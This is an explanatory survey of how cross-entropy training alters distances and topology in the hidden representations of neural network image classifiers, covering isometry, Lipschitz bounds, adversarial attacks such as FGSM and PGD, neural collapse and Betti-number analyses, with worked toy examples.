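# How Cross-Entropy Training Distorts Distances in Neural Network Representations, and What That Does to Robustness

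## Distances between hidden representations, and what it means to break them

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, passes it through a series of layers and returns one label from a fixed list. Each layer turns the input into a new list of numbers, so the distance between two inputs can change from layer to layer. Two photographs of cats that differ in thousands of pixels can end up very close together, while two photographs that look identical to a person can end up far apart. Most classifiers learn by cross-entropy training, which adjusts the network to put high probability on the correct labels. Researchers study how this training affects distances partly because a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip the label.

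Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022) write in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness* that cross-entropy training usually breaks the metric structure of the data (the full set of distances between data points), both within and between classes, and that this can make a network unstable "near locations where such structure is not preserved". Those locations are regions of input space that may or may not be close to any actual photograph. A network could badly distort distances in the empty region between cat and dog photographs and still be stable at every photograph of a cat or dog.

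The earlier version of the paper partly concedes this. It notes that nobody knows how strongly an ordinary cross-entropy network stretches distances, and that if it stretched them very little except at a few breaking points, it should still be robust. The journal version, *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* (2025), drops the sentence about locations. It keeps the claim that training breaks the structure, and adds that on toy data, a network trained to preserve within-class distances preserves them everywhere except around decision boundaries.

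### Four points on a line

Suppose we have four inputs, each a single number. The inputs 0 and 1 are cats, and 3 and 4 are dogs. Their **distance matrix** lists every pairwise distance, so the row for input 0 is 0, 1, 3, 4 and the row for input 1 is 1, 0, 2, 3.

A **representation** is the vector of activations that an input produces in a given hidden layer. If a layer has two neurons and input 1 gives them the activations 0.6 and 0.8, then (0.6, 0.8) is that layer's representation of input 1. The representations also have a distance matrix, and comparing it with the inputs' distance matrix shows how the layer has changed the metric structure.

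An **isometry** leaves the distance matrix unchanged. For example, the map from x to (0.6x, 0.8x) is an isometry. It sends 1 to (0.6, 0.8) and 4 to (2.4, 3.2), which are 3 apart, just as 1 and 4 are. A **within-class isometry** preserves the distances between points with the same label but can change the others. If a map sends 0, 1, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 13, 14, the cats are still 1 apart, as are the dogs, but the gap between the classes grows from 2 to 12. Beshkov and colleagues first called this a local isometry, but they use the within-class name in the 2025 version because members of one class can lie in disconnected parts of input space.

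The **Lipschitz constant** of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, or the smallest K for which d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K·d(x, y) holds for all pairs. Joining the points of the within-class isometry with straight lines gives a map with slope 1 inside each class and 6 between them. Its global constant is 6, while its local constant within 0.5 of input 0 is 1. The **decision boundary** is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. If the final layer predicts "cat" below 7 and "dog" above it, the boundary is at input 2, because the map sends 2 to 7.

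*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) starts from a guarantee that combines these two ideas. A network that cannot stretch distances much, followed by a classifier that is robust in the representation space, is also robust in input space. If a representation is a distance d from the threshold, no input change smaller than d/K can flip the label. Input 1's representation is 6 below the threshold, so the guarantee covers any change smaller than 6/6 = 1, which is the true distance to the boundary. Input 0's representation is 7 below, so the guarantee covers changes smaller than about 1.17, although the boundary is 2 away. A large global constant weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily bring the boundary closer.

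Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh (2023) note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, so researchers estimate lower and upper bounds instead. The steepest slope found at the data points gives a lower bound, and the product of the layers' constants gives an upper bound. On a two-dimensional toy problem with three classes, the bounds were about 136 and 389. Sampling a million points across the whole input region gave 144, with the steepest change near the decision boundary. For ResNet50, a standard image network, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Khromov and Singh consider the lower bound the better guide to behaviour around the data.

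### The loss and the attacks

The last layer of a classifier gives one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{d} e^{z_d}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

With two classes and scores of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other, the correct class gets probability 0.88 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. Doubling the winning score to 4 raises the probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.02. The loss depends only on the scores and the label, and has no term for the distance between two inputs. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) includes a proof that the loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, meaning it can change by at most √2 times as much as the scores do. So if a tiny change to a photograph raises the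 loss sharply, the network amplified that change when it computed the scores from the pixels.

An **adversarial perturbation** is a small input change chosen to alter the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it relative to a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a radius, which limits it. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit is a change of 0.1 in the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change to any pixel, but a change of 2.8 in Euclidean distance. Beshkov and colleagues preserve Euclidean distances but test against attacks in the maximum norm, so even a perfect isometry would not directly give a robustness radius for those attacks.

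The fast gradient sign method, **FGSM**, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step of size ε in whichever direction raises the loss for each pixel:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

If the gradient over three pixels is (0.3, −0.02, 0.001) and ε is 0.1, the attack adds 0.1 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Projected gradient descent (**PGD**) takes several smaller steps like this and moves the result back into the allowed region after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats both methods as attempts to find the input with the highest loss in that region. **Adversarial training** means training a network on such inputs instead of clean ones.

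### Four ways to break a distance

"Breaking metric structure" can refer to quite different changes, which affect robustness differently. The table shows what each change does to the four points.

| Distortion | 0 (cat) | 1 (cat) | 3 (dog) | 4 (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rescaling | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Contraction within classes | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Local stretching between classes | 0 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
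| Change of shape (a fold at 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Uniform rescaling is harmless. It multiplies every distance and the Lipschitz constant by ten, but a final layer with its threshold at 20 instead of 2 gives the same answers as before. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses a measure that rescaling does not change, the average distance between points of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres. This ratio is 1/3 for the original four points, both before and after rescaling. Contraction lowers it to about 0.05, and local stretching lowers it to about 0.08, so a fall in the ratio does not show whether a network has squeezed its classes or pushed them apart.

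Contraction and expansion affect robustness in opposite ways. A map that contracts the neighbourhood of a cat image also shrinks any perturbation of that image. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) includes a recipe for provably robust networks that works this way. Each layer shrinks differences by a fixed factor, and if the factor is 0.5, ten layers reduce a perturbation to less than a thousandth of its size. The network is robust as long as the winning score's margin exceeds what remains of the perturbation. Contraction therefore seems an unlikely cause of instability, although it does lose information. Two very different cats become hard to tell apart, and late in cross-entropy training contraction can go as far as neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a single point.

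Local stretching fits the word "break" much better. Where the map from input to representation is steep, a small change in the input causes a large change in the representation, which is what an attacker wants.

In topology, a **homeomorphism** is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. It can bend and stretch a shape but never merge or separate its parts. A map can fail to be a homeomorphism by gluing, which sends different points to the same place (as the fold does with the two cats), or by cutting, which separates points that used to be neighbours. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), by Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, supports the view that classifiers work by simplifying the shape of the data layer by layer. Building on this, Beshkov and colleagues argue that networks that classify use structure-breaking maps, and that such maps are unlikely to be robust. The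 inference is stronger for cutting than for gluing, because gluing two cats together does not reduce robustness, although gluing a cat to a dog makes it impossible to classify both correctly, however small the perturbation.

### Why a cut is really a steep slope

Ordinary networks cannot cut, because each layer multiplies by a matrix, adds a constant and applies an activation function, and the usual activation functions are continuous. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a ReLU network acting on a compact manifold (a smooth surface of finite extent, say) fails to be a homeomorphism only when it glues points together, meaning that it sends several points to one. Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* shows that a layer with tanh activation and an invertible weight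 matrix cannot glue points either. Cutting would require a discontinuous activation function. *Topology-Aware Activation Functions in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one, named Split, but replaces it with a smooth approximation because gradient training does not work with the original.

The networks that Beshkov and colleagues train use tanh, so they are continuous, and cannot literally have the "discontinuous" representations that the paper attributes to cross-entropy. A continuous network can, however, stretch a narrow strip of its input by a large factor. Suppose the cats reached up to 1.99 and the dogs began at 2.01, and the layer placed the two groups 12 apart. The average slope across the strip would be 12/0.02 = 600. If a finite sample has no points in the strip, this stretching cannot be distinguished from a tear.

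The harm the strip does depends on where the data lie. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes the limiting case, in which a function jumps between classes exactly halfway between two training points of different classes. The slope there is infinite, so the function has no Lipschitz constant. Yet it still classifies each training point correctly under any perturbation shorter than half the distance between them, and no classifier could protect both points against larger perturbations.

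### Why anyone expects distances to survive

The case for preserving distances comes partly from neuroscience. Beshkov and colleagues note that a population of neurons carries the most information if its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, but recordings often show low-dimensional, smooth activity. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), by Stringer and colleagues, offered a way to reconcile the two, using recordings from awake mice viewing natural images. They ranked the independent directions in which the population's activity varies from most variance to least, and found that the variance in the nth direction falls off as 1/n, so the tenth has a tenth of the variance of the first. They also proved that if the variance fell off more slowly, the neural code could not be smooth, and small changes in the image could dominate the activity. This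 suggests that the cortex carries as much detail as it can while keeping its responses smooth, and Beshkov and colleagues conclude that artificial networks should also map nearby inputs to nearby representations.

Later work has complicated the premise. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar power law in the primary visual cortex of macaques, though from only 166 neurons, compared with roughly 10,000 in the mouse data. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) finds that two exponents fit the mouse data better than one, and that variance along the later directions falls faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. This faster decay is still compatible with a smooth code. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *The cortical critical power law balances energy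 and information*. They calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could recover the stimulus and found no loss when the code stops being smooth, because the erratic part is in the high-frequency components and the decoder can rely on the others. They explain the observed exponent by the energy cost of neural activity instead. However, their analysis uses random noise, so it does not show that a non-smooth code would withstand perturbations chosen by an adversary.

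Even if the premise is granted, smoothness is a much weaker property than isometry. Multiplying every input by 100 is smooth, and so is sending every input to zero. The cortical argument supports a limit on how much a representation stretches distances, but not on how much it shrinks them. Beshkov and colleagues justify isometry on different grounds, arguing that the structure of data lies in its distances and that a truthful representation should reflect them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that networks do badly on a related standard. Computer vision researchers commonly used distance between network features to approximate perceptual distance, yet networks assign an image and its adversarial version to different classes even when no person could tell the two apart.

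The Euclidean distances between points determine their arrangement up to translation, rotation and reflection. If the mapping from inputs to a network's last hidden layer were an isometry, meaning that it preserved all distances, the linear classifier on top could therefore do no better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. This is why Beshkov and colleagues ask for isometry only within classes.

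Classification therefore needs some change to between-class distances, and how much depends on how close the classes are to begin with. If two inputs with different labels nearly coincide, any function that classifies both correctly must be very steep between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no such pairs in standard image datasets, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, while attacks in experiments typically move an image by at most 0.031. For handwritten digits the figures are 0.737 and 0.1.

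They also proved that when classes lie at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is always correct and withstands every perturbation up to size r, built from scores whose local Lipschitz constant around the data is only 1/r. The score for each class is the input's distance to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and the lowest score wins. If the CIFAR-10 training images are taken as all of the data, r is 0.106, the constant is about 9.4, and the right class's score is at least 2 lower than any other. If a trained network has the same gap but a far steeper slope near its training images, the steeper slope comes from training, because the images can be classified with that gap without it.

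## Why cross-entropy pulls each class together and pushes classes apart

The final linear classifier reads only the output of the **penultimate layer**, the last hidden layer. Call that output h. The classifier has one row of weights $w_c$ for each class, stacked in a matrix W. It computes the scores by multiplying h by W and adding a constant for each class. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is p − $\mathbf{y}$, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label, and the chain rule turns this into a gradient for h:

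$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^\top (p - \mathbf{y}) = \sum_c p_c\,(w_c - w_y).$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes a cat image's representation towards the cat weights and away from the weights of every other class. The push away from each class is proportional to the probability the network gives that class. If the network gives "dog" 0.3 and "truck" 0.001, the push away from the dog weights is far stronger than the push away from the truck weights.

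No other image appears in the formula, so the push on one cat does not depend on where the other cats are. The loss also does not depend on most directions of h. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, and with ten classes W uses at most ten directions of that space. Moving h along any of the remaining 502 or more leaves the scores and the loss unchanged.

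The push weakens as p approaches $\mathbf{y}$, but it never stops, because softmax never gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 when the scores are finite. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up all the scores always lowers the loss.

### Two cats in a plane

Suppose there are two classes, and each representation is a point (a, b) in a plane that can move freely. Fix the cat weights at (1, 0) and the dog weights at (−1, 0), with no added constants. A cat at (a, b) scores a for "cat" and −a for "dog", so its loss and the pushes on it are

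$$L = \log(1 + e^{-2a}), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{2a}}, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 0.$$

The push is about 0.238 for a cat at a = 1 but only about 0.005 for a cat at a = 3, which the network already classifies correctly with probability close to 1. The trailing cat moves about 48 times as fast at first, so the gap narrows. If each cat moves at a speed equal to its push, the one that starts at 1 reaches 3 when the other has reached only 3.34. After ten times as long, they are about 0.05 apart. A dog that starts at −1 moves the opposite way and is at −3 when the first cat reaches 3, so the distance between them has grown from 2 to 6.

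But if one cat has b = 0 and the other has b = 5, this training never brings their b values closer together.

*On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) reaches the same result without following the points over time. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so replacing the scores of all the cats with their average never raises the average loss. The cats at 1 and 3 have losses of 0.127 and 0.002, an average of 0.065. If both sat at 2, the loss would be 0.018. A network flexible enough to give every cat the same scores can therefore lower its loss by doing so, unless the cats' scores already differ only by a constant added to every class, which softmax ignores.

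### How pairs of images enter the training

Training also moves the classifier's weights. The gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c - \mathbf{y}_c)h$, so each cat image adds a multiple of its own representation to the cat weights. The cat weights therefore drift towards a weighted average of the cat representations. Since training pushes each cat representation along the cat weights, it also pushes each one towards the others.

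Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, made this exact. They split the average loss over n images into two parts by adding and subtracting a penalty on the weights:

$$L_{CE} = \underbrace{-\frac1n\sum_i w_{y_i}^\top h_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2}_{f_1} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \log\sum_k e^{w_k^\top h_i} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\|w_k\|^2}_{f_2}.$$

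Whatever the weights are, the loss is at least the minimum of f₁ plus the minimum of f₂. The minimum of f₁ occurs when each class's weights are proportional to the average of its representations, and substituting those weights gives

$$\min f_1 = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n^2}\sum_i \sum_{j:\,y_j = y_i} h_i^\top h_j,$$

a sum over pairs of images from the same class. The minimum of f₂ gives terms that push all the representations apart. Cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on a pairwise loss, and Boudiaf and colleagues interpret lowering it as implicitly shrinking distances within classes and enlarging distances between them.

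That interpretation depends on the representations having a fixed length. For vectors of length 1, the dot product of two representations is 1 minus half their squared distance, so raising the dot products brings same-class images together. Without fixed lengths, the term can also improve because the vectors get longer. With cats at (1, 0) and (3, 0), the sum of dot products is 16, counting each cat paired with itself. Moving the second cat onto the first closes the gap but lowers the sum to 4, which makes the term worse. Boudiaf and colleagues did not normalise the representations during training in their experiments, because doing so hurt the results.

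They also call the procedure only "approximate" bound optimisation. The weights that minimise f₁ come from ordinary class averages, while those that minimise f₂ come from averages weighted by the predicted probabilities. The two sets of weights agree only as the predicted probabilities approach the true labels.

The practical evidence is still good. On photographs of 200 bird species, the image their cross-entropy network placed nearest to the query showed the right species 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Many of the earlier methods trained explicitly on distances between pairs. The network also used dropout and label smoothing (slightly softened target probabilities), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of plain cross-entropy.

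### Rescaling, weight decay and shared weights

Some of the fall in the loss comes from an increase in overall scale. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2022), in *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning*, give an example with a softmax classifier that scores each class by minus the squared distance from the image to the class average. If the unsquared distances are 1 for the correct class and 2 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.049. Doubling both distances reduces it to 0.000006, although the relative positions are the same. As in the example of the four points on a line, this rescaling is harmless in itself. But because it keeps lowering the loss, cross-entropy has no minimum unless something limits the size of the outputs, as E and Wojtowytsch point out.

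In practice that limit usually comes from **weight decay**, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains why penalising the classifier alone is not enough. A network can shrink the classifier's weights and enlarge the representations to match, which lowers the penalty without changing the scores. The loss can then go to zero without the classes collapsing.

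Suppose we add a penalty on the representations themselves to the example in the plane, equal to 0.005 times the squared length of h for each cat. The penalty creates an inward pull of 0.01a, which balances the outward push of 2/(1 + e^{2a}) at a ≈ 2.24. The cat at a = 1 moves out to that point, and the cat at a = 3 moves back to it. The penalty also shrinks b to zero, so both cats end at (2.24, 0) and the initial gap of 5 in the b direction disappears. Real weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers, so it limits the representations only indirectly.

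A real network cannot move one representation alone, because the same weights compute all of them. In a linear layer h = Vx, a training step on a cat image x that shifts its representation by a vector d also shifts the representation of another image x′ by d times x·x′/‖x‖². If this factor is 0.8, the second representation moves 80% as far in the same direction. The representations of similar images therefore move together, which helps when the images share a label and makes them harder to separate when they don't.

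The shifts also occur only in the directions that W uses to compute the scores. If W stays fixed, the spread along all other directions keeps the size set by the random initial weights. If those weights were small, this spread becomes negligible compared with the growing scores, even without weight decay.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard types of network on seven image datasets. They continued into the **terminal phase of training**, which begins when the network first classifies every training image correctly. From then on, training error stays at about zero while the loss continues to fall. They observed four changes during this phase and named them **neural collapse**. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the representation of the $i$th image in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the average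 for that class, $\mu_G$ the average over all classes, and $C$ the number of classes.

- **NC1, collapse within classes.** Every representation approaches its class average: $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$.
- **NC2, a simplex of class averages.** Measured from $\mu_G$, the class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles: $\cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\ \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$ for every pair of classes.
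- **NC3, alignment with the classifier.** Each class's weights come to point the same way as its average: $\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} \to \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|}$.
- **NC4, nearest average.** The class with the highest score becomes the class with the nearest average: $\arg\max_c z_c \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$.

The arrangement in NC2 is a **simplex equiangular tight frame**. With two classes the averages point in opposite directions, with three they are 120 degrees apart, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. No arrangement can give every pair a larger angle. If C unit vectors all have the same pairwise cosine s, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)s. This can't be negative, so s is at least −1/(C − 1).

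Under full collapse, the distance matrix of the training images has only two values, 0 for images of the same class and one fixed distance for images of different classes. A cat is then as far from a dog as from a truck. In this limit, the claim by Beshkov and colleagues that cross-entropy breaks the metric structure both within and between classes is correct for the training images. The same tendency appeared in their toy experiment, where a small tanh network trained with cross-entropy alone on two interlocked rings pulled the points of each ring much closer together in its last layer.

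Real networks may stop well short of the limit. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured all four properties in feedforward networks of many widths and depths after 80 epochs of training on photographed house numbers. Most had not collapsed, although the pattern of active and inactive neurons already separated the classes in the wide and deep networks.

Collapse on training images also does not guarantee collapse on new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on its test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training set was associated with worse test performance. This matters for robustness because attackers usually perturb test images.

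Collapse also concerns only distances. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) mapped the connections within each layer for each class, using maps modelled on the connectomes of brain imaging. It found that these maps became more variable within a class as training went on, even as the representations converged.

### Proofs that treat representations as free

The usual explanation of neural collapse is the **unconstrained-features model**. Modern networks have so many parameters that they can fit almost any outputs on their training data. The model therefore drops everything below the penultimate layer and treats each training image's representation as a free variable, like the cats in the plane. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise cross-entropy plus squared penalties on the classifier's weights, the representations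 and the added constants:

$$\min_{W,\,H,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(Wh_i + \beta,\ y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_\beta}{2}\|\beta\|^2.$$

Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum is a collapsed simplex. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a strict saddle, from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Any training method that can escape these saddles will therefore reach collapse. They tested the geometry by fixing the classifier of a ResNet18 as a simplex from the start and reducing the penultimate layer to one neuron per class. This saved over 20% of the memory with no loss in test performance.

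Fixing the length of the representations bounds them, as a penalty does. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, place one vector per class on a unit sphere and show that the simplex again minimizes the loss, provided the space has at least C − 1 dimensions.

These proofs leave out the input. The model can put the representations of a cat photograph and a dog photograph at opposite corners of the simplex even if the photographs differ in a single pixel, whereas a real network would need a very steep slope between them. The model also has no representation for a perturbed photograph that is not in the training set. The proofs therefore explain why the training points end up where they do, but not how the network behaves between those points, which is where an attack takes place.

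Collapse does not by itself make a network fragile. E and Wojtowytsch note that if the classes are a positive distance apart in input space, a function that is constant on each class extends to an infinitely smooth function on the whole space. Such a function could be flat around every training image, and would then be both perfectly collapsed and robust.

Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse makes networks more robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, long enough to reach the terminal phase, then attacked the training images with ten PGD steps and the usual limit of 0.031 per pixel. Accuracy fell to zero and the simplex disappeared. When they steered each image towards a chosen wrong class, its representation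 ended up pointing in almost the same direction as that class's average. The clean images' representations formed tight clusters, but a small change to an image was enough to move its representation from one cluster to another.

### Collapse when the network must compute its representations

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 restores the network, and in part the data, to the analysis. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyzes the training of a two-layer ReLU network with cross-entropy, small initial weights and no weight decay. It assumes that any two images have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. This strong assumption holds approximately for simple real data.

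Early in training, the neurons turn towards the data of particular classes, which makes the representations of different classes perpendicular. Later the representations of class k settle, up to the overall scale of the weights, into the form

$$h(x) = (s_k\, u_k \cdot x)\ \bar\phi_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $\bar\phi_k$ are fixed directions and $s_k$ is a fixed number. Of everything that distinguished two cats, only their projections onto $u_k$ survive. Each class collapses to a line through the origin rather than to a point. If two cats have projections of 1 and 2, one representation stays twice as long as the other, and since the weights keep growing, the gap between them grows too. Relative to the size of the representations, most of the variation within the class has vanished, but the absolute distance between two cats may be larger than before. Scaling every representation to length 1, as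 some normalisation layers do, would complete the collapse to a point.

The class averages are perpendicular because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. Subtracting the overall average turns perpendicular vectors of equal length into a simplex. The result supports the idea that shared weights can remove variation without any penalty.

Shallow networks do not always collapse, however. E and Wojtowytsch consider three points on a line, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to another, and show that a shallow network can't choose its outputs at the three points independently, so the argument for collapse fails. They conclude that the last layers collapse a class only if earlier layers have already arranged it conveniently. According to the summary in *CÆNL* (2026), Hong and Ling found that collapse in shallow ReLU networks depends on the architecture and the signal-to-noise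 ratio, and that with a weak signal a network can collapse and still generalise badly. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that training certain very wide three-layer networks does lead to NC1, and also to a vanishing test error.

Depth makes collapse easier. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. It derives how the ratio of within-class to between-class variation falls from layer to layer, and finds that the total compression depends mainly on the number of layers divided by their width.

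Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, study architectures in current use. They show that with weight decay, the same number of images in each class and no duplicate images, every global minimum of a deep enough network is approximately collapsed, under both cross-entropy and squared loss. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the depth, so quadrupling the depth about halves it.

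The proof relies on deeper residual networks being able to move representations with a smaller weight penalty. A residual network adds a small change to its representation at each block. To multiply a number by e ≈ 2.72 over L blocks, each block needs a weight of about 1/L, so the total penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is about 1/L. With 100 blocks it is 0.01. As depth increases, the penalty for moving each training image's representation to any position approaches zero, and the free-features model becomes accurate. In experiments with 2 to 34 blocks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, deeper networks collapsed further. The guarantee is weaker for blocks with two linear layers, where the weight decay must shrink as the network gets deeper. With constant weight decay, collapse is impossible on some datasets.

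The theorem describes the best possible solutions, which training may not find. Its proof also shows that collapse constrains the rest of the map very little. In the proof's construction, the blocks form groups, one for each training image, and each group moves its image along a smooth path to that image's corner of the simplex. The loss depends only on the endpoints, so the proof places no limit on how sharply the network separates a training image from a slightly altered copy.

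## How layers change the shape of the data: folding, gluing and cutting

Neural collapse describes where training images end up in the last hidden layer, but earlier layers also rearrange the data. Beshkov and colleagues claim that classifiers break the shape of the data and are fragile as a result. Testing this claim requires a measure of shape that ignores distance.

### Counting pieces, loops and cavities

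**Betti numbers** count the pieces and holes in a shape. β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops around a hole, and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. A solid ball has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a ring has (1, 1, 0) and a hollow sphere has (1, 0, 1). Bending or stretching a shape doesn't change its Betti numbers.

Suppose two classes form rings that interlock like neighbouring links in a chain. Together they have Betti numbers (2, 2, 0), but so do two rings lying side by side on a table, so Betti numbers can't distinguish the two arrangements. Their **linking numbers** differ. To compute the linking number, we draw the rings on paper and choose a direction around each. We give each crossing between them a +1 or −1, depending on the directions of the two strands and which is on top, then halve the total. The interlocked rings cross twice with the same sign, which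 gives 1 or −1. The separate rings give 0.

### How Betti numbers fall from layer to layer

A dataset is a finite set of points, so strictly speaking it has many pieces and no loops. Researchers therefore join points that lie within a chosen distance of each other, called the scale, and count the holes in the resulting shape. If the scale is too small, every point is a separate piece, and if it is too large, everything merges into one piece.

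In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim built three datasets with known Betti numbers. The first had nine disks in the holes of a larger disk, the second had nine pairs of linked thick rings, and the third had nine nests, each made of a ball inside a sphere inside a larger sphere. In each nest, the middle sphere was in one class and the rest in the other. They trained networks of four to ten layers with cross-entropy until they classified every training point and about 99.99% of new points correctly, and collected at least 30 networks of each design. To keep a layer's overall stretching from affecting the Betti numbers, they measured distance in steps through a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours. They chose a scale that gave the known Betti numbers for the input and used it for every layer.

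In nearly every network, each class ended up as a single piece with no holes. Betti numbers fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, and with tanh they occasionally rose from one layer to the next. The loops of the linked rings took the most layers to disappear. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last few layers.

They then reduced each image of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers and trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the three Betti numbers for the zeros, at the finest of three scales. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of replacing them with zero.

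| Activation | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 30 | 9 |

At the coarsest scale, the same zeros already formed a single piece with no holes before they entered the network, so there was nothing to simplify. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks that learn by reducing prediction errors locally. The number of pieces in the handwritten digits again fell from layer to layer, but the trend was informative only in a narrow range of scales. At smaller scales the points were too fragmented, and at larger scales they merged too quickly.

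### Gluing or just moving closer

Naitzat and colleagues attribute ReLU's lead to its ability to glue points together. A ReLU layer can shift an awkward part of the data until all its coordinates are negative, then send it all to a single point. Tanh can't do this in exact arithmetic because it is one-to-one. But in the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning, tanh(10) and tanh(20) both round to exactly 1. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that tanh networks change the shape of the data through such rounding.

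Leaky ReLU doesn't fit this explanation well. It is one-to-one like tanh, yet the leaky ReLU network reduced the zeros to a single piece by layer 8, while the tanh network still had 9 features left at layer 10. Betti numbers measured this way can therefore fall quickly even when the activation doesn't glue points together. The method joins close neighbours, so a layer that brings two parts of the data close together can have the same effect on the count as one that merges them.

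Beshkov separated the two effects in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear map plus a constant in each. Linear programming can check whether a point in one region has exactly the same representation as a point in another, and Beshkov counted only the changes in shape caused by these exact overlaps. In one example, a network bent a line segment until its ends nearly met. The standard method reported a loop, but the exact method correctly found none.

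Beshkov then repeated the measurements on the three datasets Naitzat and colleagues designed, each with 7,500 to 8,000 points. The standard method reproduced the rapid fall in Betti numbers, but with the exact method they fell much more gradually. In a separate experiment on nested spheres with alternating labels, Beshkov plotted each layer of one network with five hidden layers and found that it glued points only at the end.

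The exact method can miss some gluing because it checks only regions that contain at least one data point, and it can count overlaps with places the real data never reach. It also needs too much computation for large networks. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the early "simplification" is a change in distances that leaves the shape intact.

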